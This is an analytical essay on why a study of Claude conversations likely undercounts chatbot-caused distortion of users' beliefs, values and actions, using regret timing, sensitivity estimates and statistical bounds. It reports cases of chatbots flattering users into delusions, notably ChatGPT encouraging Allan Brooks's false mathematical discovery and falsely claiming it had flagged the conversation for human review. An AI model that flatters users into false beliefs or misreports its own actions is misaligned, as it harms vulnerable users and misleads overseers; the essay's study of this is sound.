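The same question arises for more serious decisions. Sharma and colleagues believe that people must discover their values for themselves, and warn that a chatbot risks disempowering people if it replaces their value judgments with its own, even with good intentions. Researchers could make the same mistake. If someone leaves their partner on a chatbot's advice and is glad they did, a researcher who calls the decision inauthentic is claiming to know that person's values better than they do.

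This objection deserves to be taken seriously. People ask for advice because they want it to affect what they do, and they don't accept everything they hear. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings for potential harm could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who knowingly prefers to leave certain decisions to a chatbot may be acting on their own values.

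The researchers argue that people can lose their own judgment without noticing and recognise it years later, as in relationships where people gradually "lose themselves". If a woman says at forty that she spent her thirties repeating her husband's opinions, it would be odd to insist that nothing was wrong until she noticed. The researchers also argue that the effects can compound. Someone who acts on values that are not their own may end up with a job and friends that suit those values, and then have fewer reminders of what they used to care about.

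This reply seems right, since a lack of regret does not prove that a choice was the person's own, but it gives no way to tell which unregretted choices are distorted. The convincing examples all involve people who eventually recognised what had happened. Later judgments can also be wrong. After a lonely year, or under the influence of a new partner, someone may decide that an earlier choice was never really theirs, even though it was at the time.

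A more useful test may be whether the person would still stand by the choice if they knew how the chatbot had influenced it. For example, someone who left their partner might learn that the chatbot would have supported staying just as confidently if they had leaned that way. If they still stand by leaving, it is hard to call the choice distorted, but if they start to doubt it, there is a case for calling it distorted even though they had no regrets before. This test relies on the person's own judgment without requiring them to have noticed the influence, but logs will almost never show what they would conclude.

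The researchers take both sides on whether a choice is distorted only if the person disowns it. They write that they would consider the slanted posts in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues to be action distortion, without asking whether the posts' writers regretted them. Yet the researchers' own rules for values and actions require some sign that the user disowns what they thought or did. The number of missing cases therefore depends partly on a philosophical choice. Someone who requires that sign will see fewer missing cases than someone who thinks people can be mistaken about their own values.

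### False beliefs and inauthentic values

The objection about overriding the user is much weaker for false beliefs, because a researcher can call a belief false without judging what the person cares about. People who ask a chatbot a factual question generally want a true answer, so a false one is bad by their own standards.

We can sometimes criticise a choice that the person does not regret. Suppose a chatbot convinces someone that their partner is having an affair, and they end the relationship, but there was no affair. If they would have stayed had they known this, the decision was wrong by their own standard, even if they never find out. This criticism does not depend on claiming that they should have valued the relationship more.

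There is no comparable check for inauthentic values. If a chatbot persuades someone that one lie is reason enough to leave, no record or witness can show whether that principle is their own. The best evidence is what they say about their values, but if that differs from what they said a year ago, they may have genuinely changed their mind.

Many conversations about relationships mix factual claims with value judgments. Sharma and colleagues note that a claim about someone's height is a matter of fact, while a claim about their moral character is closer to a value judgment. When a chatbot calls a partner "manipulative", it both describes the partner's behaviour and condemns them. Judgments of character were the most common way in which conversations risked distorting users' values, so this overlap is not rare. If a user suspects an affair, talking to the partner might settle whether it happened,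 but not whether it is reason enough to leave.

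## Regret that never reaches the conversation log

Some people later realise that a chatbot led them wrong. Two weeks after sending a breakup message that Claude wrote, someone might realise that they still wanted the relationship and would never have ended it in those words. Sharma and colleagues could count that regret only if the person typed it in the same conversation before the researchers collected the log. People can act on regret in many other ways, most of which leave no trace in the log.

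### Where the regret goes

| What the person does | What remains | Would reading all their Claude conversations together reveal the regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing and keeps using Claude | Nothing | No |
| Tells a friend, a therapist or the company's support staff | Someone's memory, or an email | No |
| Writes about it in a new conversation | Another Claude log | Yes |
| Tells a different chatbot | Another company's log | No |
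| Stops using chatbots | An inactive account | No, only that they stopped |
| Becomes too ill to write, or dies | An inactive account | No, only that they stopped |

The study treated each conversation separately, so it could not match a complaint in a new conversation to advice given in an earlier one. Linking each user's conversations would have let it detect regret voiced this way, but very little of the other regret it missed.

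Much of the regret that people tell a chatbot about may still appear in new conversations, because people have few reasons to reopen an old one. Chatbots can now carry information from one conversation to the next, so a user may not think of a new conversation as a fresh start. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025 so that it could draw on details from a user's earlier chats. Someone who opens a new conversation with a chatbot like this and writes "that message made everything worse" can expect it to know which message they mean.

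Sharma and colleagues describe some Claude users who treated the chatbot as a partner and kept "memory files" so that the relationship could continue after a conversation ended. These users could easily receive advice in one logged conversation and express regret about it in a different one.

Regret can also go uncounted when someone reports it to a different chatbot. If someone tells Claude that they regret following ChatGPT's advice, the study should not count this as actual harm, because the advice came from ChatGPT. That rule is reasonable in a study of Claude. But if OpenAI used the same rule for its own logs, neither company would count this person, because OpenAI's logs would not include the complaint to Claude.

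### Why people leave without complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman described silent dissatisfaction in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a company can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Leaving is usually easy for a customer and avoids an argument, while complaining takes time and effort and may achieve nothing. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*, Hirschman calls exit "impersonal" because the customer never has to confront the company, which learns of its failure from statistics.

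Someone who regrets a chatbot's advice has even less reason to complain than someone who bought a faulty kettle. A shop can replace the kettle, but a chatbot can't unsend a message the user sent on its advice and can only apologize. Switching to a rival chatbot takes a few minutes. The company then has one fewer active user, and that count doesn't show whether the person left because the advice ended their marriage or because they thought the subscription was too expensive.

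Hirschman arrived at the idea while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways performed so poorly when they faced competition from trucks. He concluded that the railways had lost "the most aroused and potentially most vocal customers", as quoted in The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*. Those customers' complaints might have led to improvements, but they had switched to trucks. If chatbot users behave similarly, those with the strongest regrets are among the first to leave, and the remaining logs would make the harm look milder as well as rarer.

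Hirschman also argued that loyalty, or attachment to an organisation, makes people slower to leave and more likely to speak up. In the Claude study, among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, the share with signs of actual harm rose with the severity of all four amplifying factors, most strongly with emotional attachment and treating the chatbot as an authority. Hirschman's argument suggests a second explanation for this finding, which is that attached users may be more likely to come back and say they regret what they did.

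Part of the association between attachment and detected harm could reflect who complains, rather than chatbots harming attached users more often. Attached users have more reason to return and reproach the chatbot. A person who thinks of it as a partner may well tell it "you made me do stupid things", whereas a person who used it once to write a text probably won't bother. Complaints are unlikely to explain the whole association, because most of the detected cases were false beliefs, which could be counted without a complaint.

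Leaving and complaining are separate decisions, as the political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1974, so people can do both or neither. It is easy to do neither after getting bad advice from a chatbot. Someone can regret one message but keep using the chatbot for recipes and work emails, and they would look like a satisfied customer in the company's data.

Sharma and colleagues don't report what share of users ever rate a conversation, or how often people reopen one after a week or a month, so we can't use their study to estimate how many people stay silent. They warn that the people who give ratings are self-selected and may be more likely to rate conversations that went especially well or badly. Complaint rates from shops or airlines would be a poor substitute, because those customers can hope for a refund.

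### Regret takes time

Even people who are willing to complain need time to find out that something is wrong. They have to act on the advice, face the consequences, and connect those consequences to the advice. A message to an ex can go badly within a minute, but someone who resigns with a chatbot's encouragement may enjoy the first month, run short of money in the third, and blame the job market until the sixth.

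The Claude conversations came from a single week. An invented example shows how much regret a short period of observation can miss. Suppose that everyone in a group will eventually regret a chatbot's advice, after 30 days on average, and that researchers can observe each conversation for three days after the advice. Suppose also that the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that someone who does not yet feel regret is equally likely to begin feeling it on any later day, however long they have already gone without it. If the average delay is *m* days, the share of people who feel regret within *t* days is:

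1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

With *t* = 3 and *m* = 30, this is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. So more than 90% of the people who will regret the advice do not yet regret it when the researchers stop looking.

| Average delay before regret (invented) | Share who feel regret within 3 days | Share who feel regret within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 7 days | 35% | 99% |
| 30 days | 9.5% | 63% |
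| 1 year | 0.8% | 8% |

The 9.5% is the most that could appear in the logs, because it includes people who feel regret but don't mention it. If 1,000 people took an average of 30 days to feel regret, about 95 would feel it in time to mention it in the same conversation. If one in five of those did, the researchers could find 19.

The exponential distribution may also overestimate early regret, because it makes regret more likely to begin on the first day than on any other. That doesn't fit decisions whose consequences take time to appear. Suppose instead that the consequence arrives after an average of 15 days and the regret an average of 15 days later, with both delays exponential. The average total is still 30 days, but only about 1.8% of people would feel regret within the first three.

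Observing people for only a short time also overstates the share of their regrets that come quickly. Imagine 100 people who come to regret a message and 100 who come to regret a larger decision, such as leaving a job, after an average of one day and 30 days respectively. Within three days, about 95 people would regret their message and about ten would regret their larger decision. A researcher who stopped after three days would find that about nine in ten regrets were about messages, although the true share is half.

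The regret that Sharma and colleagues found fits this pattern, since it was mostly about sent messages and often immediate. Messages may be where chatbots most often lead people to act against their values. But a one-week sample would probably look much the same if just as many people later regretted resignations and divorces.

These calculations assume that researchers sample a conversation soon after the advice. But a sample from one week in December could also include a November conversation that someone reopened that week to complain. If the sample included all such conversations, and people used the chatbot at a steady rate, complaints about old advice would roughly make up for later complaints about that week's advice. The delay would then reduce the count only slightly, and most of the undercount would come from people who never go back to complain. The paper's description of its sample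 doesn't make clear how it treated reopened conversations.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued from surveys and experiments that in the short term people are troubled more by what they did, but in the long term they are troubled more by what they failed to do. A chatbot can contribute to either kind of regret, by writing an angry message for someone or by reassuring them for months that there is no hurry to see a doctor or call an estranged brother.

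The study's rule for action distortion requires an action, so a missed opportunity would be difficult to count even if the user returned to the same conversation years later and described it. The regrets that last longest are therefore the least likely to appear in the log in time and the hardest to count under the rule.

Waiting for years could also mislead researchers, because some of the regret that appears after ten years will be about decisions that were right at the time. Gilovich and Medvec suggested that people forget the pressures that once held them back, so a chance they had good reason to pass up can later seem wasted.

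### Allan Brooks's nineteen days

The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, shows how long a chatbot log can continue without the user expressing regret. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked ChatGPT about the number. ChatGPT praised his idea that numbers might change over time and encouraged him to develop it into a new kind of mathematics. It later told him the theory could break the encryption that banks and governments rely on. On 15 May he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

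Brooks realised on 24 May that none of it was real. Milton counts 19 days for the episode, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, describes it as lasting "nearly a month" in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), the exchange took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words.

A log collected on any day before 24 May would have contained a great deal of doubt but, judging by the published accounts, no regret about trusting the chatbot. Brooks repeatedly asked whether he was crazy. On 13 May he asked ChatGPT whether the theory existed only within their conversation, and it assured him the theory was real. Later he wrote that he needed human help and had lost his mind, and ChatGPT responded with compliments. His brother told him to snap out of it, but by then Brooks trusted the chatbot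 more.

Brooks was not in the Claude study, but under its rules his log would have been classified differently at different times. He had acted on a false belief by 15 May, and saying so in the conversation would have been enough for actualized reality distortion. His warnings to the authorities could count as action distortion only once he disowned them. He did so on 24 May, when he told ChatGPT that it had made him carry the weight of humanity while he was playing with his children.

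A conversation with another chatbot, Google's Gemini, changed Brooks's mind. He had already described the theory to Gemini, which replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if it worked. On 24 May he asked again in more neutral terms, and Gemini put the chance that he had made such a discovery close to zero. He then spent half an hour passing arguments between Gemini and ChatGPT. If he had closed ChatGPT after Gemini's first answer that day, the evidence that he had recognised the delusion would have been in Google's logs, and he would still have believed in his discovery when he sent his last messages to ChatGPT.

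Brooks complained with unusual persistence, but with little result. He asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI, and it falsely told him that it had marked the conversation for human review. Adler found that when Brooks wrote to the company's support team, an early reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Another encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs down. Milton also quotes a more serious reply, in which a staff member acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks later told his story to The New York Times and sued OpenAI.

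Many people would have given up much earlier, and shame would have kept some from starting. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brooks describes his shame and embarrassment and says he had suicidal thoughts. A person who feels foolish for believing a chatbot may not want to tell anyone, especially the chatbot.

Brooks's decision to speak publicly helped another man, James, who asked NPR to use only his middle name. James had come to believe that ChatGPT was alive, and he had spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. He still believed this when he began reading the article about Brooks, but a few paragraphs in he realised that the same thing had happened to him. He sent the article to friends, who had not known how deeply he was involved, and later joined a support group that Brooks had helped to found.

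NPR doesn't describe a final message from James to the chatbot, and there is little reason to expect one. He had wanted to rescue it because he thought it was alive. Once he stopped believing that, he had more reason to tell his friends than to tell the chatbot.

A moderator of the support group told NPR that some people who have recently come out of a delusion still speak of their chatbot with reverence. These people might tell the chatbot that the delusion is over without expressing the regret that the study uses to identify action distortion.

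### When a person cannot write again

Illness or death can also end a conversation before the person can reconsider it. Etienne Brisson, another founder of the support group, began looking for similar cases after a relative who believed ChatGPT was sentient spent three weeks in hospital involuntarily. He wrote to about 25 people on Reddit, and around ten replied. He told NPR that their accounts included six deaths or hospitalisations. Brisson was searching for troubling experiences, so the replies can't be used to estimate how common such outcomes are. Still, these outcomes suggest why researchers may hear about some of the most serious cases only from relatives.

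Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in early February 2025, at age 29. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had not told her parents or her best friend how distressed she was, and that her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had confided in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry. Her family learned this months after her death, when her friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations.

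Nobody can know what Rottenberg would later have thought of those conversations. The log would look the same if she had recovered and stopped using the chatbot. In the Claude study, a log that ended without clear evidence of what happened would not count toward the rate of actual harm, whether the user lived or died.

Even a complete count might not include her death as harm caused by a chatbot. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional support and gave her the number of a crisis line, although it is unclear whether she called. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress, and she might still be alive. In a New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), Reiley wrote that "Harry didn't kill Sophie", but that AI had catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst.

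Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to share her thoughts with her therapist or anyone else. OpenAI told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in difficult moments with advice from mental health experts.

Reiley's view depends on what her daughter would have done without the chatbot. Her daughter might have confided in a friend, or she might have told no one. The question is still open, even though the family has the full log and knows what happened afterwards, which is far more than researchers usually have.

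In autumn 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR calculated that this would be more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. The estimate is based on what these users write, so it does not show how many of them later found help or whether the chatbot made that more or less likely.

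In their summaries of severely vulnerable users, Sharma and colleagues describe other people whose friends or family did not know the full situation, and some who could not tell their doctors or therapists how bad things were. The chatbot company may then have the only record of the person's distress, and the people who know what happened next may not know it exists. Rottenberg's family found her record because a friend asked to see her laptop.

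## When the count is a lower bound, and what finding none shows

Estimating the true number of cases requires knowing the method's sensitivity, which nobody has measured. We can still list the steps between a harmful conversation and its detection, put a rough number on each, and see how much the estimate depends on it.

### Six steps from harm to detection

Suppose Claude writes a message that doesn't reflect what a user cares about, and the user sends it. For Sharma and colleagues to count this as actualized action distortion, the user has to recognise the problem, return to the same conversation (or still be in it), express regret there, and blame the chatbot. The screener then has to keep the conversation. Finally, the more capable model has to flag it, which means grading the potential for harm as at least moderate and answering Yes under the action distortion rule. Sensitivity is the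 product of the six probabilities:

sensitivity = recognises × returns × voices × blames × passes screener × is flagged

The table follows 1,000 such users through the steps. The value for the screener comes from the researchers' own test, in which the screener dropped nearly 12% of the relevant conversations. The other values are invented.

| Step | Share who pass | Users left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
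| Recognises the harm | 0.5 | 500 |
| Returns to the conversation | 0.3 | 150 |
| Voices regret | 0.5 | 75 |
| Blames the chatbot | 0.8 | 60 |
| Passes the screener | 0.88 | 53 |
| Is flagged by the model | 0.8 | 42 |

With these values, sensitivity is about 4%, and the roughly 270 detected cases would imply about 6,400 real ones, or one conversation in 235.

The screener is the only step with a measured value, but it affects sensitivity much less than the user's own behaviour does. A perfect screener would raise sensitivity from 4.2% to 4.8%, while doubling the share of users who return would double it. Modest disagreements about the values of the first four steps also compound, as the next table shows by holding the last two steps constant.

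| Assumptions | Recognises | Returns | Voices | Blames | Sensitivity | Implied cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 24% | 1,100 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.2% | 6,400 |
| Pessimistic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4% | 61,000 |

None of the individual values looks absurd, but the highest total is 55 times the lowest. The pessimistic total of 61,000 cases is hard to believe, because the model rated only about 45,000 conversations as having even mild potential for action distortion. Many of the cases would have to come from conversations that it rated "none" or did not process.

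Each probability has to describe the people who passed the earlier steps, and using averages for all users can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the affected users are attached to the chatbot. Half of the attached users return, and 90% would speak up if they did. Among the other users, 10% return and 10% would speak up if they did. The averages are 30% and 50%, and multiplying them suggests that 15% of affected users return and speak up. But 45% of the attached users and 1% of the others do both, so the correct figure is 23%. Using 15% would overestimate the number of hidden cases by about half.

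Reality distortion takes fewer steps to detect, because the user only has to express the false belief with conviction or report acting on it. If one in four did so, and the last two steps worked equally well, sensitivity would be about 18%, and the roughly 720 detections would imply about 4,100 cases. In the published rates, actualized reality distortion is 2.7 times as common as actualized action distortion, but on these assumptions it would be less common.

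### What a missing marker shows

Most conversations contain no marker of actualized harm. Most of these may well have done no harm, but the missing markers are poor evidence of that if sensitivity is low.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations lead to harm. If sensitivity is 5%, five of the harmful conversations contain a marker and 95 don't. Assuming harmless conversations never contain a marker, 995 conversations have none, and 95 of these are harmful. The probability of harm in a conversation without a marker is therefore 95/995, or 9.5%. If sensitivity were 90%, only ten harmful conversations would lack a marker, and the probability would fall to 10/910, or 1.1%.

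This is an application of Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. If *p* is the probability of harm before looking for a marker and *s* is the sensitivity, then:

P(harm, given no marker) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

When *s* is zero, the answer is *p*, and looking adds no information. This applies to more than 98% of the Claude sample, which the model never checked for actual harm. Many of those conversations were probably harmless, but the lack of detected markers isn't evidence that they were.

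Medical researchers have had the same problem with small trials. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It included 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were needed. The trial had only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result if one treatment was better by the amount its researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates that differed by up to 20 percentage points.

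*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* has the opposite title but makes a largely compatible argument. It explains that the probability of something before we look must be a weighted average of the probabilities we would assign after finding a sign and after finding none. So if finding a marker would raise the probability of harm, finding none must lower it at least slightly. In the example with 5% sensitivity, a marker raises the probability from 10% to 100%, but only one conversation in 200 contains one. In the other 199, the probability falls by about half a percentage point.

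The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is best understood as saying that absence of evidence is usually not much evidence of absence. That seems the right way to read the Claude results. A user who never complains is slightly less likely to have been harmed than we would have thought before checking, but the difference may be too small to matter.

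Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a statistically significant benefit, but the combined data showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Combining the trials helped because each had too few patients, but a larger sample of chatbot logs would still miss silent users. If 4% of affected users leave a detectable marker, researchers with ten times as many conversations would find about ten times as many markers and still miss 96% of the cases.

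### Zero cases in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues found no actualized value judgment distortion in 1,499,397 conversations. Finding none in such a large sample is strong evidence that people rarely leave the marker required to count a case, but it may be very weak evidence that they rarely come to hold values that are not their own.

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to interpret a count of zero. If an event has probability *p* in each conversation, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a large sample, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If *p* were any higher, more than 95% of samples would include at least one detection, so 3/*n* is a reasonable upper limit on *p*.

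Finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations puts an upper limit of about one in 500,000, or 0.0002%, on the detectable rate, which is the true rate multiplied by the method's sensitivity. If the method detects every case, the true rate could be as high as about three per 1.5 million conversations. At 1% sensitivity, it could be as high as about 300 per 1.5 million, because even with 300 real cases in the sample there would be a 5% chance of detecting none.

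A sensitivity of 1% may be too high an estimate for such a strict rule. If only 10% of affected users recognise that the value was not their own, only 10% of those who return disown it in words, and the other steps keep their values from the first table, sensitivity is about 0.17%, and about 1,800 cases remain possible. At a sensitivity of 0.04%, nearly all of the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion could have ended in actual distortion, even though none was found.

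The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Catching a million and a half fish instead of a hundred would make the scientist more confident but provide no evidence about small fish. The value judgment rule probably isn't quite this bad, since the researchers' results for rated conversations imply at least one detection. But one or a few detections don't show how many cases the rule missed.

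If users explicitly told Claude in one conversation in 10,000 that it had talked them into a moral view they now rejected, the sample would have contained about 150 such statements. The screener and the model would have had to miss all of them for the count to be zero. Such statements must therefore be very rare, unless the model is very bad at recognising them.

The calculation also treats conversations as independent. Several conversations with one person about the same moral question provide less information than the same number with different people. Accounting for this would raise the upper limit, but probably by much less than the uncertainty about sensitivity.

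### When false positives break the lower bound

The calculations so far assume that every detection is real. That assumption is risky when events are rare, because a small error rate can produce many false positives. Someone who read all 1.5 million conversations and wrongly saw actual harm in one in every 1,000 harmless ones would report about 1,500 false cases, more than the roughly 990 cases the study detected.

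The model checked far fewer conversations, but false positives could still make up much of the count. If it wrongly answered Yes in 5% of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, it would produce 360 false positives, half of the roughly 720 detections. For action distortion, an error rate of only 2% across 13,172 conversations would produce about 263 false positives, almost the entire count.

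Whether the published rates are still a lower bound depends on how the false positives compare with the missed cases. It helps to use the method's *precision*, which is the share of detections that are real. Multiplying the number of detections by precision gives the number of real cases the method found, and so does multiplying the true number of cases by sensitivity. Therefore:

true cases = detections × precision / sensitivity

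The detected count is a lower bound when precision is at least as high as sensitivity. The next table uses invented values to apply this to the roughly 720 detections of reality distortion.

| Precision | Sensitivity | True cases | Is 720 a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 2,000 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 720 | Only just |
| 50% | 75% | 480 | No |
| 10% | 18% | 400 | No |

The lower-bound claim is fairly robust for action distortion. If the model detects only 4% of real cases, the count is still below the true number even when nineteen out of twenty detections are false. The claim is weaker for reality distortion. Users who hold a false belief often state it, so the model misses fewer cases, and it can easily mistake a true or reasonable belief for a false one. If someone tells Claude that an ex-partner is following them and becomes more certain during the conversation, the model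 has to judge from the log alone whether the person is deluded or in danger.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections. The lack of many detections is good evidence that the model doesn't answer Yes very often. Even if every detection of reality distortion in the main sample were wrong, the model would have wrongly answered Yes in at most about 10% of the 7,200 conversations.

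A model can have a low error rate on harmless conversations even if most of its detections are wrong. Suppose 72 of the 7,200 conversations involved actual reality distortion, and the model found them all. If it also answered Yes in 9% of the others, it would produce about 640 false positives. About 90% of its detections would then be wrong, even though it classified more than 90% of the harmless conversations correctly. We can't tell from the small number of detections whether this is the case or nearly all of them are real.

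The argument also depends on someone noticing false detections. The researchers could read rated conversations, but they don't report how many detections they checked or how many were wrong. In the main sample, they had only machine-written summaries. Tuning the instructions on known positive examples does little to test whether the model would reject similar but harmless conversations.

Another part of the study shows how a rare category can contain many misclassified conversations. The model was supposed to identify users who treated the chatbot as an authority over them. It flagged 539 conversations as moderate or severe, about 0.036% of the sample, which is a rate between those for actualized action distortion and actualized reality distortion. In the second most common pattern among these conversations, users instead cast themselves as the superior and required the chatbot to call them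 "Master" or act as their servant.

This example also gives the researchers' argument some support, because they found the mistake by studying the summaries and might have noticed a similar pattern among the detections of actual harm if there had been one. The regret in the published summary for action distortion, such as "it wasn't me", would also be hard to misread as satisfaction. It therefore seems unlikely that most of the action distortion detections are false, although the evidence isn't enough to estimate how many are.

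Even if every detection were correct, the counts would not give a lower bound on bad decisions, because an unknown number of the detected cases could be false beliefs without consequences or complaints about overuse. A lower bound on the share of conversations that are harmful is also not a lower bound on the share of people harmed. If one of 100 users had 100 harmful conversations and the other 99 had one harmless conversation each, about half of the conversations would be harmful, but only 1% of the users would have been harmed. If each user instead had many harmless conversations and one harmful one, a small share of the conversations would be harmful, but every user would have been harmed.

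### How high the true rates could be

Counting only the Yes answers treats every Unknown as if no harm had occurred. Another approach is to treat Unknown as missing data and calculate the rate twice, first with no harm in any Unknown case and then with harm in all of them. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach to show what researchers can conclude from data before they make assumptions about the outcomes they didn't observe.

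The lower end of the range is the rate if none of the unknown cases involved harm, and the upper end is the rate if all of them did. For reality distortion, the lower end is the published 0.048%, and the upper end is 7,200 divided by 1,499,397, or 0.48%. The next table gives the same calculation for all three kinds. The last column also counts every conversation with mild potential as harmful, using the approximate rates in Anthropic's chart.

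| Kind of distortion | Lower end | Upper end, moderate or severe potential only | Upper end, including mild potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.048% | 0.48% | 2.1% |
| Action | 0.018% | 0.88% | 3.0% |
| Value judgment | 0% | 0.53% | 2.0% |

These calculations need the total number of flagged conversations. The paper gives totals when describing the data behind its summaries, so they might have covered only some of the flagged conversations. They appear to be complete, because all three are within 3% of estimates based on the chart. The chart shows moderate reality distortion potential in about one conversation in 245 and severe potential in one in 1,300, which adds up to about 7,270 conversations, compared with 7,200 in the paper. The same calculation gives about 7,850 for value judgments and 13,500 for actions, compared with 7,883 and 13,172.

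The middle column is based on the assumption that each kind of harm occurred only in conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential of the same kind. This can't be exactly right, because the screener drops some relevant conversations and the model sometimes grades a harmful one as mild. Someone might also be harmed by following a chatbot's advice after a conversation that looked ordinary. Without any assumption about the unchecked conversations, the upper end would be close to 100%, which is too high to be useful.

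The lower end also requires assuming that the Yes answers are correct. If they could all be wrong, the lower end would fall to zero for every kind.

The upper ends shouldn't be taken as estimates. For action distortion, the upper end would mean that every user in a flagged conversation acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 flagged conversations, users asked Claude to write complete news articles for social media, with detailed instructions about style and how to avoid detection as AI-written text. Some of those articles may have been bad for readers, but there is little reason to think that all of these users acted against their own values.

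The ranges overlap too much to show which kind of distortion is most common. Reality distortion has the highest lower end, but action distortion has the highest upper end, and value judgment distortion could be more common than either despite its count of zero. Someone who ranks the three by their published rates assumes that users are about equally likely to leave a marker of each.

The researchers could narrow the ranges without collecting more data by publishing the number of conversations in which the model answered No. The paper doesn't give this number, so the upper ends above include those conversations as possible harm. If the model had answered No in 4,000 of the 13,172 conversations flagged for action distortion potential, and those answers were correct, the upper end would fall from 0.88% to 0.61%.

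Readers can also add their own assumption. For example, if at most one in five of the flagged conversations without a Yes answer ended in harm, the upper end would be about 0.13% for reality distortion and 0.19% for action distortion. People will disagree about whether one in five is reasonable, but stating a number makes it clear what they disagree about.

The same approach can also test the invented values in the first table. Those values implied about 6,400 cases of action distortion, and the screener would have kept about 5,600 of them. If all of these were among the 13,172 flagged conversations, about 43% of flagged conversations would have ended with someone acting against their values. That seems high, because moderate potential can mean only that a user asked what to do several times and received specific instructions. Either a larger share of users must report harm than the table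 assumes, or many cases were in conversations that the model graded as mild.

### Comparing groups and periods

A method that misses most cases can still be useful for comparisons. If it detects 4% of cases in two groups, and one group has twice as many detections for its size, that group probably does have about twice the rate of harm. This works only if sensitivity is the same in both groups. Leaving false positives aside, the relationship is:

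ratio of observed rates = ratio of true rates × ratio of sensitivities

Attached users may well break this condition. Suppose 60% of attached users return to the conversation and 80% of those who return voice their regret, while 30% of other users return and 50% of those voice theirs. If everything else is equal, the method is 3.2 times as sensitive for attached users, so they would appear to suffer action distortion 3.2 times as often even if the true rates were the same.

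There are other reasons to expect such a difference. In the summaries, attached users often have long conversations, some with 200 exchanges or more, so the consequences of a message have more time to appear in the same log. Some also have nobody else to tell. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance on the chatbot, about a quarter involve users whose other sources of support are absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. Someone with close friends may tell them about a disastrous message rather than Claude.

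The action distortion rule adds to the association more directly, because it also counts regret about depending on the chatbot. People who are attached to a chatbot or rely on it are especially likely to express this regret, whether or not they followed bad advice.

Attachment could also make users less likely to complain. One example in the grading instructions for severe attachment is a user who apologises to the chatbot for possibly upsetting it and rewrites a message three times to please it. That user might find it very hard to say "you made me do it", so the method could understate harm among the most attached users. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring sensitivity separately in each group.

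Comparisons between topics have the same problem. In Anthropic's chart, about 0.65% of conversations about society and culture show actual harm, compared with 0.57% for relationships and lifestyle. Moderate or severe potential for harm is less common in society and culture, at about 6.2% compared with 9.5%. The ratio of actual to potential harm is therefore nearly twice as high for society and culture, but this difference may mostly reflect the counting rules. Users who come to believe a political conspiracy theory can be counted as soon as they express conviction, while users who regret a breakup message are counted only if they come back and blame the chatbot.

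The equation also applies to changes over time. In the rated conversations, signs of actualized reality distortion rose sharply from around June 2025 and reached about 1% in August before partly declining. Sharma and colleagues used the same classification system for every month, so a change in the classifiers can't explain the rise. But the share of affected users who revealed their beliefs could have risen. If it went from 10% to 20%, the observed rate would double even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

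The researchers suggest that the increase may have happened because users became more comfortable discussing vulnerable subjects. The people who gave ratings may also have changed. As Claude became better at ordinary tasks, fewer users may have rated conversations to report simple failures, leaving a larger share of ratings on personal conversations. The increase began at about the time Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out, but the researchers note that it happened gradually over several months.

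There is some evidence that users' openness was not the only thing that changed. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also rose, including within the subjects where that potential was most common. Those grades depend partly on what the chatbot wrote, so they are less sensitive to whether users report what happened. This makes a real increase in harm more plausible than the markers alone would, but it is not conclusive because both trends come from people who chose to rate a conversation.

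The partial decline after August is just as hard to interpret, because Claude may have been misleading fewer people, or people who accepted its claims may have become less likely to say so.

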